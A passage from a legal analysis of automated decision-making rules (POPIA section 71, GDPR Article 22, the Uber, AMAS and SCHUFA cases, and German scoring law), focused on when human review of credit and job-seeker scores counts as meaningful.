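Nobody appears to have enforced section 71, though the evidence is indirect. In October 2026, the Information Regulator's public list, *Enforcement Notices*, contained seven POPIA notices, including notices to the police, the justice department, the pharmacy chain Dis-Chem and WhatsApp. The list gives names and dates but not the sections breached, and it is incomplete. It omits notices to the Electoral Commission, Blouberg municipality and Lancet Laboratories that TimesLIVE reported in *Regulator issues enforcement notices to IEC, WhatsApp for breach of Popia* (2024). A notice about automated decisions could therefore exist without appearing on the list.

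The cases that commentators describe concern matters other than section 71. The Electoral Commission had poor access controls. The Regulator fined First National Bank one million rand after an incident compromised clients' data, as Tredger reports in *SA's data legislation advancing but gaps remain* (2026). The Department of Basic Education was fined five million rand over the publication of school-leaving results in newspapers, but the High Court in Pretoria set aside the enforcement notice behind the fine, according to Juta's *Data Privacy Roundup for 2026 Q2* (2026). Another court halved a municipality's fine of 500,000 rand, partly because the breach affected only one person. That reasoning matters for section 71 because a complaint about a refused loan usually concerns one person too.

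The Regulator has also struggled to collect fines. Its chairperson, Pansy Tlakula, said that public bodies had challenged the large fines in court and that the Regulator had not received the money (Mzekandaba, 2026, *POPIA grace period limits regulator's fines*).

By June 2026, the Information Regulator's register of approved codes of conduct contained only two, one for credit bureaus and one for banks. Both took effect on 4 November 2022 and are due for review five years later. The banking code came from an association of 33 banks, and the credit bureau code from an association with 30 of the 44 registered bureaus. The loan refusals in Cases A to E would therefore fall in the only sector where a bank might rely on a code instead of the contract exception.

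Whether the codes contain the necessary measures is in dispute. According to Leipsig, the Act is circular. Section 71 requires a code to specify "appropriate measures", section 60 requires codes to specify measures for automated decisions "as referred to in section 71", and neither section describes them. Leipsig found no approved code that filled the gap. But when the Information Regulator announced the codes in October 2022, it stated that they outline how to protect data subjects' legitimate interests in automated decisions. Both could be right if the codes deal with the matter only in general terms. A court would then have to decide whether a general promise counts as specifying appropriate measures.

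The codes may also help to explain the silence. Section 77 lets the Regulator decline to act on a complaint if the code has its own complaints procedure and the complainant has not used it. A refused applicant may have to go to the code's adjudicator first, and those cases would not appear among the Regulator's notices. The Act requires adjudicators to report the number and nature of complaints to the Regulator every year, so their reports would be better evidence of use than the list of notices.

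Applicants may also not know that they have anything to complain about. Leipsig found no duty in section 71, or in section 18, the Act's notification rule, to tell people that a computer made a decision about them. Section 18 concerns the collection of information, which happens before the decision. A report from South African regulators on AI in finance recommends telling consumers when companies use AI in decisions, according to the law firm Werksmans, but the report is not binding.

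AI policy has not filled the gap either. In a September 2026 interview, Tlakula complained that South Africa did not even have a national AI policy, "so it's a free for all" (Mzekandaba, *InfoReg unpacks regulatory complexities posed by AI*). Her colleagues worried more about AI models that keep personal information for too long, and about developers who consult the Regulator only when they are ready to expand. Two months later Sizwe Snail ka Mtuze, one of the Regulator's first members, argued for a separate AI body that would cooperate with it on data matters (Mzekandaba, *InfoReg must not be AI regulator, says ex-member*). Werksmans did not expect legislation specific to AI in 2026.

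### Whether section 71 gives a right to an explanation

Section 71 of POPIA does not use the word "explanation". Novazi concludes that the Act contains no explicit right to an explanation, but argues that courts can infer one from the duty to provide enough information about the underlying logic, together with the Act's rules on openness and data quality. Novazi distinguishes a general account of how the system works, given before or after the decision, from an account of why it reached a particular decision about a particular person.

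A bank that wanted to say as little as possible could rely on the phrase "the underlying logic of the automated processing". The phrase seems to describe the system, and parliament could have written "reasons for the decision" if it had wanted reasons. The bank could then send every refused applicant the same paragraph, saying that it considers time in the current job and missed payments.

The rest of the sentence makes that difficult, because the information has to be sufficient for the data subject to make representations "about a decision". Its adequacy therefore depends on what the applicant can do with it. If the bank requires a 50 percent chance of repayment, the applicant with two years in her job and three missed payments is refused, because her chance is 27 percent. If one of the missed payments is an error, correcting it raises her chance to 45 percent, and she is still refused.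 If two are errors, correcting both raises it to 65 percent, and she gets the loan. The general paragraph does not tell her how many missed payments the bank counted or that two corrections would change the outcome, so she would be guessing if she wrote to the bank. On this argument, the Act requires an explanation of the individual decision whenever a general one leaves the applicant unable to challenge it, which will be often.

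Novazi also relies on the Court of Justice, which has required explanations of automated credit assessments under the GDPR. Novazi accepts, however, that European reasoning does not transfer automatically to South Africa's constitutional setting. Section 32 of the South African constitution also offers some support, because it gives everyone access to information that another person holds if they need it to exercise or protect a right. An applicant could invoke it alongside section 71.

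Novazi and Leipsig disagree about notice. Novazi reads subsection 3 together with sections 16 to 18 as a duty to tell people that automated decisions are taking place. Leipsig reads section 18 more closely and is more persuasive on it. But the duty to notify might come from subsection 3 itself, which requires the organisation to "provide an opportunity" for representations, because a bank that never mentions the opportunity has arguably not provided one.

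Even a generous interpretation would leave many applicants without an explanation. Subsection 3 does not apply if the bank relies on a code of conduct, or if a loan officer's involvement takes the decision outside section 71. Novazi therefore wants parliament to write an explicit right to an explanation into the Act, define meaningful human oversight and require independent audits.

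## What "solely automated" means when a person signs

Most disputes about automated decision clauses are about whether a decision was "solely" automated. A bank is much more likely to argue that an employee took part in the decision than to deny that a computer processed the application or that a refusal matters to the applicant. If the employee's involvement was real, neither Article 22 nor section 71 applies. Nobody appears to have enforced section 71, so the evidence on what counts as real involvement comes from Europe.

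Whether the applicant gets any information can also depend on what the employee did. Article 15 of the GDPR lets people ask for meaningful information about the logic of automated decisions, and Metikoš (2023) describes a long-running dispute over whether this covers every automated decision or only those within Article 22. If it covers only Article 22 decisions, the applicant first has to show that the employee did nothing, and the bank holds most of the evidence.

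The words "automated processing" are neutral about technology, but "solely" makes the clause depend on how a decision is made, which the company controls. A bank cannot make a refused loan matter less to the applicant, but it can easily have an employee click a button before the letter goes out.

Human involvement stops a decision from being "solely automated" only if it occurs in the individual applicant's case. In Case A, the 1978 points table, the bank's credit committee chose every rule, and people also choose the data and the cut-off for a learned model. If those choices counted, no decision would be solely automated.

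### The 2018 standard

The EU's data protection authorities wrote in their 2018 guidelines that an organisation cannot avoid Article 22 "by fabricating human involvement". Their example is a person who routinely applies automatically generated profiles without actually influencing the result. To count as human involvement, the oversight must be more than a token gesture. The reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision, and should consider all the relevant data.

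The guidelines also describe a decision that is not solely automated. A system produces what is in effect a recommendation, and a person reviews it and takes other factors into account before deciding.

Many real reviewers fall between the two examples. Suppose a loan officer reads each file carefully and agrees with the score every time. She has had no influence if that means changing results, but she has if it means being ready to overrule the score when she finds a reason to. The guidelines do not choose between these meanings. They set no minimum number of reversals and do not mention how long a review should take, although an officer with 30 seconds per file cannot consider all the relevant data, even if she has the authority to overrule the score.

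Privacy International (2017), a campaign group, noticed a related weakness in the authorities' consultation draft. The draft distinguished between a human who decides on a loan using a profile "produced by purely automated means" and an algorithm that decides and sends out the answer. The group welcomed the statement on fabricated involvement but asked for stronger guidance on this distinction. The difference can be small in practice, because an officer who has only the profile has nothing else to base her decision on.

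The authorities advised organisations that carry out a data protection impact assessment, which the GDPR requires for high-risk processing, to record how much human involvement there is and at what stage. A regulator or court can then compare that record with what the staff did.

### Uber and Ola in Amsterdam

In 2021 and 2023, Dutch courts reached opposite conclusions about the same review process at the ride-hailing company Uber. Uber had closed the accounts of four drivers, three based in the UK and one in Portugal, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre. It accused them of fraud. WageIndicator's *April 2023*, a case summary, records that Uber had no personal contact with the drivers and did not hear their side, and that they lost significant income.

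Uber described a two-stage process. Software looked for signs of fraud using dozens of rules, as the law firm BDK Advokati's *Uber judgment* explains, and a risk team then investigated. The Dutch firm De Clercq adds that Uber closed an account only if two team members agreed. In March 2021 the Amsterdam District Court accepted Uber's description as evidence of meaningful human intervention and rejected the drivers' claim.

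The Amsterdam Court of Appeal disagreed on 4 April 2023. Uber said that staff in Kraków had investigated each case by hand, but the court held that Uber had not shown their work to be much more than "a purely symbolic act". The court also had no examples or figures for cases in which the team had talked to a driver after a first warning and a temporary block before deciding whether to close the account. It found that Uber had wrongly refused information to three of the four drivers. BDK Advokati reports that the fourth driver's case was not established.

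Both courts heard about the same two employees, but the District Court relied on Uber's description of the procedure, while the Court of Appeal asked what the employees had actually done. That difference matters more than the number of reviewers, because two people who look only at the software's fraud signal add nothing to it by agreeing. The Court of Appeal could rule without establishing what happened in Kraków, because Uber, which had the records, could not show that the employees had done much there. Fountain Court Chambers, the barristers' chambers of a lawyer who assisted the drivers, presents the ruling as a defeat for the defence that there were "humans in the loop".

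The court ordered Uber to give the drivers access to the data behind the closures. Uber could not rely on trade secrets to withhold information needed to explain the decisions, according to Eurofound's *Amsterdam Court of Appeal rules Uber violated data protection rights* (2023). In October 2023, the District Court ruled that Uber had not complied in the case of two drivers. By then, the penalty of 4,000 euros a day had reached 584,000 euros, according to WageIndicator's *October 2023* (2023). The drivers still depended on a lawsuit that Worker Info Exchange, a campaigning organisation, had brought in support of their union.

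The Court of Appeal decided two linked cases on the same day. One concerned six UK-based Uber drivers who wanted to know how the company matched them with passengers, set prices and calculated ratings. The other concerned Uber's rival Ola, which kept a "fraud probability score" and an earnings profile on its drivers. According to *Between Humans and Machines* (Biber, 2024), the court treated assigning rides, calculating prices, rating drivers and scoring them for fraud as automated decisions. Ola had already lost in part in 2021, in a judgment that van Bekkum and Zuiderveen Borgesius (2021) describe as the first in the Netherlands to recognise a right to an explanation of the logic behind a fully automated decision.

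Human review was much less of an obstacle in these cases. No employee can plausibly consider which driver should collect a passenger who is already waiting. Reviewers tend to be involved in slow, individually important decisions, such as closing an account or refusing a loan, which are also the decisions people most want to challenge.

### Austria's job-seeker scores

Over several years, Austria's public employment service, the AMS, both lost and won the same argument about a system that it never fully introduced. *Ro 2021/04/0010-11* (2023), a judgment of the Verwaltungsgerichtshof, the country's highest administrative court, describes the system, called AMAS. It used ten kinds of data, including age group, gender, education, health impairments, care duties and the regional labour market, to estimate the probability that a job seeker would be in work for a certain number of days within a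 certain period. It then sorted people into groups with high, medium and low prospects. An adviser would discuss the result with the person and choose a support strategy. The AMS planned to make advisers use the system from 1 January 2021.

The groups affected what help job seekers could get. The trade publication PPC Land reports that those with low prospects had access to 90 to 95 percent of the support measures but not to expensive specialist training.

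In August 2020 the Austrian data protection authority banned the system from the start of 2021 unless the AMS found a proper legal basis for it. Its reasons included Article 22. The authority accepted that internal guidelines gave advisers the final decision, but pointed out that nobody outside could enforce them. It could not rule out that the score alone would decide some cases.

The Federal Administrative Court overturned the ban that December. It read Article 22 as covering only decisions made without any human intervention, and the AMS had written guidelines and trained its staff. The authority had warned that short appointments would lead advisers to copy the score. The court treated that as a question of staff supervision that did not affect whether the system was lawful.

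The Verwaltungsgerichtshof rejected this reasoning on 21 December 2023. It had waited for the EU ruling on SCHUFA's credit scores, which came two weeks earlier. It concluded that calculating a job seeker's score could itself be the automated decision if the score was decisive for the person's group. The adviser's final say did not change this, because a lender also has the final say on a loan. Training and guidelines might show that the grouping did not depend *exclusively* on the score, but they did not rule out that the score was decisive. The lower court had made no findings on which other factors advisers considered and how heavily they weighed them, so it had to reconsider the case.

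Those findings mattered because the Verwaltungsgerichtshof saw nothing in the statute governing the AMS that would satisfy Article 22's exception for decisions authorised by law. Unless the AMS could find another legal basis, a decisive score would be unlawful.

On 1 September 2025 the Federal Administrative Court again ruled for the AMS, giving more detailed reasons than before, which PPC Land quotes in translation. Advisers always interviewed the job seeker first. They were "authorized or even obliged to deviate" from the score when their own assessment differed, and the system could not overwrite their corrections. They could see an explanation of each classification and ask a colleague to check a result that looked implausible. The AMS monitored how often advisers changed the scores, so it could step in if someone accepted them routinely. The court found no indication that advisers would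 still treat the score as decisive.

The AMS had deleted everything connected with AMAS, an investment of about 2.5 million euros, in the autumn of 2020, and its head, Johannes Kopf, said that it would not revive the project (VOL.AT's *Court Sides with AMS on Algorithm*). He added that today one would probably use AI instead of the regression calculations of that time. Eurofound's *Austrian Court (BVwG) rules Public Employment Service (AMS) Algorithm Complies with GDPR* (2025) noted that the authority could still attempt an extraordinary appeal.

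The Austrian court had less evidence than the Dutch one about how staff behaved in practice. Nearly all the reasons that PPC Land reports concern the design of the process, such as training, powers and monitoring. They do not include how often advisers in the pilot, which began in 2018, corrected a wrong score. A well-designed process makes independent judgment possible, but a busy adviser can follow it and still defer to the score.

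AMAS did not take into account motivation, addiction, debts or housing, and it recorded education on a three-point scale, so an adviser who had just spoken to the job seeker knew things that the model did not. Many loan officers lack this advantage. In Case C, the officer has only the application and a score that may already reflect everything in it. She can catch errors in the data, but she has little to add unless she phones the applicant.

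### What a 97 percent agreement rate proves

In Case C the officer agrees with the score in 97 of 100 files. Suppose two officers each handle 1,000 files and agree with the score at that rate, and the score points to the wrong decision in 40 of each officer's files. The careful officer reads every file and departs from the score only when she finds a good reason. The inattentive officer knows that her manager expects some departures, so she departs from the score in 3 percent of the files, chosen at random.

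| | Careful officer | Inattentive officer |
|---|---|---|
| Departures from the score | 30 of 1,000 | 30 of 1,000 |
| Agreement rate | 97% | 97% |
| Wrong scores corrected | 30 of 40 (75%) | About 1 of 40 (3%) |
| Right scores overturned | 0 of 960 | About 29 of 960 |
| Wrong decisions at the end | 10 | About 68 |

If the bank had followed the score every time, it would have made 40 wrong decisions. The careful officer reduces that number to 10, while the inattentive one raises it to about 68. The agreement rate would not distinguish the two officers, and both would satisfy a regulator who required a minimum number of departures from the score.

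The bank can learn something from the agreement rate if it also knows how often the score is wrong. The officer departs from the score in 3 percent of files, so if the score is wrong in 3 percent of them, she might be catching every error. If it is wrong in 10 percent, she catches at most 30 percent of the errors, and if it is wrong in 20 percent, at most 15 percent. An agreement rate of 97 percent could therefore reflect excellent supervision if the score is rarely wrong, but if the score is wrong in 10 percent of files or more, she is missing most of the errors.

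The most useful figure is the override rate on wrong scores, which is 75 percent for the careful officer and 3 percent for the inattentive one. It is hard to measure, because the bank never learns whether the people it refused would have repaid. The bank could ask experienced colleagues to decide a sample of files again without seeing the score. It could also plant test files with obvious errors, such as another customer's missed payments, and count how many the officer catches. If she catches 38 out of 50, her rate is 76 percent, give or take about 12 points, which is precise enough to distinguish her from someone who guesses.

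Time per file can show that an officer did not review the documents. An officer who handles 100 files in an eight-hour day has at most 4.8 minutes for each on average. If the bank's log shows that she typically has a file open for 40 seconds, she cannot have read three payslips and six months of bank statements. A longer time proves less, because a file can stay open during lunch. How the time varies between files may be more informative than the average. HIIG, a research institute that studied how people and automated systems share lending decisions, emphasised the importance of human judgment in ambiguous cases. An officer who is using her judgment should therefore spend longer on applicants close to the cut-off than on clear cases.

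An overall agreement rate can also hide what happened to the people who were refused. Suppose the score favours 700 of the 1,000 applicants and counts against the other 300, and all of the officer's 30 departures turn a yes into a no. She still agrees with the score 97 percent of the time, but she has accepted every refusal it recommended, so her review helped none of those 300 applicants. A complaint about Case C would most likely come from one of them.

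Even a complete set of such figures describes the officer, not the decision in dispute. Article 22 protects each person, and the Amsterdam court reached different results for different drivers under the same procedure. An applicant who complains needs to know what the officer did with her file. The bank can answer if it records which documents the officer opened, for how long, and why the officer agreed. The AMS's monitoring of changed scores would reveal an adviser who almost never departs from the system, but it would not distinguish between the two officers in the table.

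### Whether people correct bad advice

The most relevant experiment comes from the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's research service. In *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues (2025) studied human oversight of AI advice in lending and hiring, the decisions that Article 22 cases usually involve. The 1,411 participants, who worked in banking or human resources in Italy and Germany, made lending or hiring decisions with recommendations from an AI system that the researchers had designed to be either fair or biased. Interviews and workshops with volunteers from the experiment followed.

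The EU Policy Lab (2025), which ran the study, reported that the professionals were just as likely to follow the advice whether or not the system had been built for fairness. Fair advice reduced gender bias in the decisions but did not remove it. The lab concluded that human oversight alone is not enough to prevent discrimination and may even perpetuate it.

An earlier summary by the EU Policy Lab (2024) reported that the overseers "largely ignored AI advice". This is compatible with the finding that they followed fair and biased advice equally often, since people who ignore most advice will follow both kinds equally rarely. They cannot have ignored all of it, because the fair system did change some outcomes. The study is therefore weak evidence that professionals defer to computers, and better evidence that they do not tell good advice from bad. They resemble the inattentive officer in Case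 C, whose departures from the score have little to do with whether it is wrong.

That result is awkward for the "solely" test. A banker who overrules a fair recommendation because of her own prejudice has used her authority to decide, so the decision is not solely automated and Article 22 does not apply. Her involvement is meaningful in the legal sense even though it made the decision worse. The drafters of the 1970s hoped that a person would add humanity and judgment, but under the clause it matters only whether the person contributed something.

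The experiment is a limited guide to real banks. The participants decided cases in a study, with no customer waiting and no manager counting files. Real officers may learn over months which scores to distrust, and they may also grow bored. The European Commission says the experiment was meant to find out whether bad outcomes call for hard restrictions on people with bad intentions or softer help for people who mean well. If the officers meant well and still could not tell good advice from bad, a rule against sham reviewers would not apply to them.

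Ben Green, an American scholar of technology policy, surveyed 41 policies that call for human oversight of government algorithms. He argued in 2022 that people mostly cannot do what these policies expect of them, and that the policies therefore lend legitimacy to flawed systems. He wanted agencies to justify using an algorithm at all, and to produce evidence that the planned oversight works, before introducing the algorithm. Under such a rule, the bank in Case C would have to run its test files before the officer saw her first real applicant, and the applicant would not have to prove anything afterwards.

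### The token reviewer

The case against "solely" is that it gives banks an incentive to add a token reviewer, and each step of the argument is plausible. Article 22 applies only if no person takes a real part in the decision. A bank that comes under it needs an exception, safeguards and an explanation of its logic, which is expensive, while adding a person is cheap. If a bank receives 10,000 applications a year and an employee spends 30 seconds approving each result, the work takes about 83 hours, or roughly two weeks of one person's time. Fifteen minutes of real review per application would take 2,500 hours. The applicant can't tell which review she got, because she receives the same letter either way. A bank that wants to keep its costs down will therefore choose the 30-second review, and the applicant will be no better off than with no reviewer.

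The reply is that, under the 2018 guidelines and the Amsterdam judgment, a decision with a symbolic reviewer is still solely automated, so the bank has paid for 83 hours of work and remains subject to Article 22. The UK has since written "meaningful human involvement" into its statute. On this view, the word "solely" does not create a loophole as long as courts look at what the reviewer does.

A token reviewer doesn't help the bank in court, but most refusals never get there. Even with a union and a campaigning organisation behind them, Uber's drivers waited more than two years between the first judgment and the appeal. The token reviewer protects the bank mainly because a refused applicant who believes that a person decided has no reason to complain about automation.

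The reply also does little to address honest deference. If an officer reads the file, tries to think for herself and follows the score because it is usually right, a court that asked only whether her involvement was real would have to say yes. The Verwaltungsgerichtshof avoided this problem by looking at the weight of the score, so that even a conscientious adviser's involvement does not remove a decision from Article 22 if the score is decisive. This test is much harder to evade than one based on the reviewer's sincerity, but it is difficult to reconcile with the word "solely" and comes close to the "solely or predominantly" that EU legislators removed from the GDPR.

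The rule is unclear under either version. Between 2020 and 2025, the Austrian authority and two courts examined one system and concluded first that it broke Article 22, then that it did not, then that it might. The final conclusion was that it did not, by which time the software no longer existed.

Case D, in which an officer signs a page written by a language model, makes the proof harder still. Reasons specific to the applicant used to be some evidence that a person had thought about the file, but a language model can produce them in seconds. The officer may read the page carefully and find it convincing, but she has still reviewed only a summary by the system she is meant to check. Under the guidelines, she should consider all the relevant data, which here means the payslips and bank statements. If the bank's log shows that she never opened them, her signature should count for little.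 If she did open them, the case is no different from Case C.

In Case E, an employee checks only a few of the files the software agent has closed, so nearly all the applicants have had a solely automated decision. Those whose files were checked probably have too, because the employee looked only after the agent had decided. Reversing a refusal later is a remedy, which the bank must make available under Article 22's safeguards anyway.

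### Other ways to write the rule

California's privacy regulator defined what a human reviewer must do. Its 2025 rules apply to technology that uses computation to "replace human decisionmaking or substantially replace human decisionmaking". A business substantially replaces human decision-making when it uses the output to decide without human involvement. To count as involved, a person must know how to interpret the output, review and analyse it together with any other relevant information, and have the authority to change the decision. This is close to the 2018 European standard, but it is binding and is part of the definition itself. A bank's lawyer could use it as a checklist, although an inattentive officer could still argue that their review met the requirement to "analyse".

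An earlier Californian draft also covered technology that "substantially facilitates" human decisions. The regulator dropped that phrase before adopting the rules, much as the EU had dropped "predominantly". Both considered extending the rules beyond decisions with token human review to those in which a person relies on a machine, and decided against it.

Colorado's 2024 AI act took the broader course, covering AI systems that make an important decision about a person or are a "substantial factor" in making it. The threshold for a substantial factor was low, since an AI system's output only had to assist in making the decision and be capable of altering the outcome. The scores used by both officers in Case C and the officer in Case D would meet that test, because it depends on what the score could do and not on what the officer was thinking. The drawback is that a company has duties even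 when its staff use a tool well. In 2025, legislators postponed the act's start after long disputes over amendments.

Unlike all of these, Article 14 of the EU's AI Act still applies to a system when a person reviews its output. The Act treats the assessment of people's creditworthiness as a high-risk use, and providers of high-risk systems must design them so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse it, and remain aware of the tendency of "automatically relying or over-relying on the output", which the Act calls automation bias. The European Commission had the same worry in 1992, but Article 14 puts it in the binding text.

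| Wording | Careful officer in Case C | Inattentive officer in Case C |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR, "solely", with the 2018 standard | Not covered | Covered, if the bank cannot show real review |
| GDPR, as the Verwaltungsgerichtshof applied it | Covered if the score is decisive | Covered if the score is decisive |
| California, "replace or substantially replace" | Not covered | Covered, if she does not analyse the file |
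| Colorado's 2024 act, "substantial factor" | Covered | Covered |
| EU AI Act, Article 14 | Oversight duties apply | Oversight duties apply |

The comparison concerns wording only, since both American states make allowances for banks that other financial laws already regulate.

A bank cannot escape Article 14 by adding a reviewer, so the incentive to hire a token one disappears. But the article applies only to AI systems. People wrote every rule in Case A's points table, so it probably falls outside the Act, though it clearly counts as "automated processing" under data protection law.

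Article 14 also requires the provider to enable the officer to remain aware of automation bias, but not to show that aware officers correct more wrong scores than unaware ones. The Joint Research Centre's findings on professionals give little reason to assume that they do. A provider could meet much of the duty with a warning on the screen beside the score. The bank would learn only from its test files whether that warning changes any decisions.

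## What counts as a decision, and which effects are serious enough

In Case B, a credit bureau calculates a score and a bank uses it to refuse the loan. The bureau can claim that it only supplied the score, and the bank that it only applied it. Article 22 restricts decisions, so someone has to work out which act was the decision and which company took it before asking whether it was solely automated.

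### The SCHUFA case

Genicot's *To Score Is to Decide* (2023) records that OQ, whom a lender had refused a loan, had a SCHUFA score of 85.96 percent. SCHUFA refused to explain the score in detail, citing trade secrecy. OQ complained to the data protection commissioner of Hesse, who rejected the complaint in June 2020 because nothing established that SCHUFA had broken paragraph 31 of the German data protection act, the special rule on scoring. OQ then went to the administrative court in Wiesbaden.

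The Wiesbaden judges believed that the score normally settles whether a lender will deal with someone, and on what terms. They also feared a gap in protection if only the lender's refusal counted as a decision, because SCHUFA would then not owe OQ an explanation and the lender could not give one. In October 2021 the judges asked the Court of Justice whether calculating a score could itself be an automated decision. SCHUFA argued that the question no longer mattered, because it had given OQ enough information and had erased the score in dispute.

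On 7 December 2023, the Court of Justice of the EU answered yes. Its reasoning can be set out in six steps:

1. Article 22 requires a decision, solely automated processing, and legal or similarly significant effects.
2. The GDPR does not define "decision", but according to recital 71 a decision may include a "measure". The word is therefore broad enough for the result of calculating how likely someone is to pay.
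3. SCHUFA calculates this probability automatically, which is profiling.
4. The Wiesbaden court found that when the probability is too low, banks refuse the loan in almost all cases.
5. The probability therefore affects the applicant at least significantly, although another company sends the refusal.
6. Calculating the probability is therefore an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it.

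The court reasoned that the purpose of Article 22 supported this result, since a narrower reading would have made the article easier to circumvent and left open the gap that worried the Wiesbaden judges.

Because the Court of Justice read Article 22 as a prohibition, SCHUFA needed an exception for every score on which a lender relied strongly, including the scores of people who had never complained. The only exception under discussion was authorisation by German law. The Wiesbaden court doubted that paragraph 31 was a valid authorisation, partly because it regulated the use of scores and not their calculation. The Court of Justice left that question to the Wiesbaden court, but added that SCHUFA would automatically be in breach if paragraph 31 was invalid.

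### Objections to the reasoning

Whether a credit score counts as a decision depends on how lenders use it. Each lender chooses its own cut-off, so OQ's 85.96 percent would have been enough for a lender that required 80 percent and too low for one that required 90. Genicot concedes that, strictly speaking, SCHUFA takes no decisions about consumers, since it has no contract with them. But if lenders refuse almost everyone with a low score, whoever calculates the score has in effect sorted the applicants. This argument is convincing when lenders use similar cut-offs, but less so when cut-offs differ widely, because the lender's choice then matters more and the score looks more like advice.

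According to Noguera (2024), a bank employee made the final decision on the loan in *Case C-634/21, OQ v. Land Hessen (C.J.E.U.)*, and companies had generally assumed that such a step kept them outside Article 22. The law firm Härting had already criticised the Advocate General who advised the court on this point, arguing that Article 22 does not apply to a decision that rests only partly or predominantly on a machine's evaluation. The court avoided the difficulty by applying "solely" to the calculation of the score, in which no SCHUFA employee takes part. The score can therefore be a solely automated decision by SCHUFA even if a bank employee reads every file with care.

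In *Key takeaways from the CJEU's recent automated decision-making rulings*, Boardman and Lölfing call the court's factual premise questionable because, in their experience as lawyers, credit bureaus' contracts typically tell lenders to consider other factors besides the score. Such a contract term is weak evidence of what lenders do, because a bank can sign it and still refuse everyone below its cut-off. But the Court of Justice relied on the Wiesbaden court's findings rather than investigating banks' behaviour itself, so a court with other evidence could reach the opposite result about the same score.

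A more serious difficulty is that "draws strongly" describes how a customer uses the score, which the scorer may not know. Suppose a bureau sends the same score to a bank that refuses everyone below a cut-off, a landlord who also asks for references, and a phone company that only uses it to set a deposit. The calculation is the same each time, but it may be a prohibited decision only for the bank. Genicot adds that the bureau has to inform people about automated decisions before it processes their data, when it cannot know how customers will use the score. Hoffmann (2023), in *Datenschutzrechtliche Grenzen für das „Scoring“*, found that the ruling left open when a score stops being decisive and how anyone could prove it.

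Credit bureaus sell scores so that companies can judge people, and they could require those companies to report how they use the scores. Genicot suggests treating every credit bureau score as a decision, and mentions the US Fair Credit Reporting Act as a model. The Act makes bureaus disclose scores and the main factors that lowered them, however their customers use them. Treating every score as a decision would be a clearer rule than the "draws strongly" test, but Article 22 would then prohibit even harmless scores unless an exception applied.

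The gap in protection is a weaker argument than it looks, because legislators could close it by, for example, requiring lenders to get the explanation from the bureau. Boardman and Lölfing suggest that courts might distinguish SCHUFA where no gap exists. Case C is such a situation, because the bank trained the model itself. But Austria's Verwaltungsgerichtshof applied the SCHUFA reasoning to the AMS's job-seeker scores, even though no second company was involved.

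### Proving that the lender relied on the score

Once the outcome depended on whether the lender relied on the score, German courts had to settle who must prove it. In March 2025, the regional court in Bamberg made reliance fairly easy to prove. It inferred reliance from the fact that companies buy scores and from bank letters the claimant had submitted, according to PayTechLaw's *The Determining Role of the Schufa Score in Third-Party Decisions*. It accepted that the score need not be the only reason for a refusal. The regional court in Bayreuth went further a month later. In LG Bayreuth's *Scoring als automatisierte Entscheidung im Einzelfall* (2025), it presumed that a company that pays for a bureau's services relies on the score, and left the bureau to rebut this.

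The higher regional court in Nuremberg disagreed in June 2025. Its order, published as *Automatisiertes Scoringverfahren stellt keine automatisierte Entscheidung im Einzelfall dar* (2025) ("automated scoring is not an automated individual decision"), held that a mere possibility that the score influenced the lender was not enough. The order (OLG Nürnberg, 2025) also placed the burden of proof on the claimant. The bureau did not have to explain how its customers used the score, because the judges thought it knew as little about that as the claimant did.

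This reopens much of the gap that the Court of Justice wanted to close. The bureau does not know what the lender did, and the lender, which does know, is not a party to the lawsuit. An applicant can therefore have a right against the bureau but be unable to prove that it applies. Janal (2026) criticised the German courts in *Der Ineffektivitätsgrundsatz in der deutschen Schufa-Rechtsprechung*. The title's "principle of ineffectiveness" is a play on the principle that national courts must make EU rights effective.

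On 21 October 2026, the Bundesgerichtshof, Germany's highest civil court, ruled on four cases against SCHUFA. One claimant had received a table of every score SCHUFA had sent out about him in the past year. Pfitzer (2026, *Auskunft zum SCHUFA-Score*) reports that SCHUFA, without explanation, gave the same bank estimates of his probability of paying that ranged from 2.13 to 22.43 percent. If each score can be a decision, SCHUFA may have made several different decisions about him for one lender within months.

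The court partly set aside the earlier judgments and sent the cases back to Dresden. Reporters disagreed about who had won. Nicolas (2026), in *SCHUFA-Urteil*, saw a ruling in favour of the data collectors, while Pfitzer concluded that the court had made proof easier. Both have a point. SCHUFA does not have to disclose anything more for now, as Hesse (2026) explains in *SCHUFA vor Gericht*, but a claimant can show that a lender relied on a score by proving that the refusal came soon after SCHUFA sent it. That is much easier than obtaining the lender's internal rules, and applicants usually know when they were refused.

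The claimant still needs a refusal. Austria's Verwaltungsgerichtshof (2026) took a similar line in June, repeating that a score must be decisive for a specific further decision. So someone who wants to check a score before looking for a flat may have no claim under these rules. Hubrig (2026), in *Transparenz erst, wenn es wehtut* ("Transparency only when it hurts"), called the German rulings a dangerous change of course that attracted little attention because SCHUFA was already replacing its old scoring model.

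Requiring a specific refusal gives courts a concrete event to examine. But whether a calculation is prohibited then depends on what another company does afterwards, which is odd for a rule that is supposed to apply without anyone invoking it. An applicant who does not know which company made the decision can complain about both. In 2024, for example, the privacy group noyb filed one complaint against the credit bureau KSV1870 and an energy supplier, according to a decision by the Austrian data protection authority (Datenschutzbehörde, 2025).

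### Germany's new scoring rule

German legislators responded by creating an exception in paragraph 37a of the data protection act, which replaced paragraph 31 on 20 November 2026. It permits automated decisions in which companies "create or use" probability values, so it covers both the bureau's calculation and the lender's refusal. The government had proposed an earlier version soon after the SCHUFA ruling, but the governing coalition broke up before that version became law.

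A company that relies on the exception may not score children or calculate scores from a person's name, age, gender, address, social media data, bank account movements or special categories of data. It must explain scores on request. People may contest a decision, give their view and have a human decide. Legislators clarified that these last three rights apply to each company's own decision, so an applicant could ask for a person at SCHUFA to reconsider the score and a person at the bank to reconsider the refusal.

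The Bundestag's *Beschlussempfehlung und Bericht des Ausschusses für Recht und Verbraucherschutz* (2026), a committee report, contains a rough estimate of how often consumers will contest unfavourable results. The committee assumed that consumers make eight million requests for information a year, that 5 percent get unfavourable results and that 5 percent of those contest them, which makes 20,000 challenges. It allowed 15 minutes for each, including getting the data and writing the reply. That is probably enough time to correct a wrong entry, but not to reassess someone's finances.

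Bitkom (2026), a digital industry association, complained that the draft of the new rule failed to create legal certainty, and objected to its complete ban on address data. In the committee, the AfD party predicted that consumers would consent to the use of the banned data to get better terms, since the GDPR's consent exception remains available.

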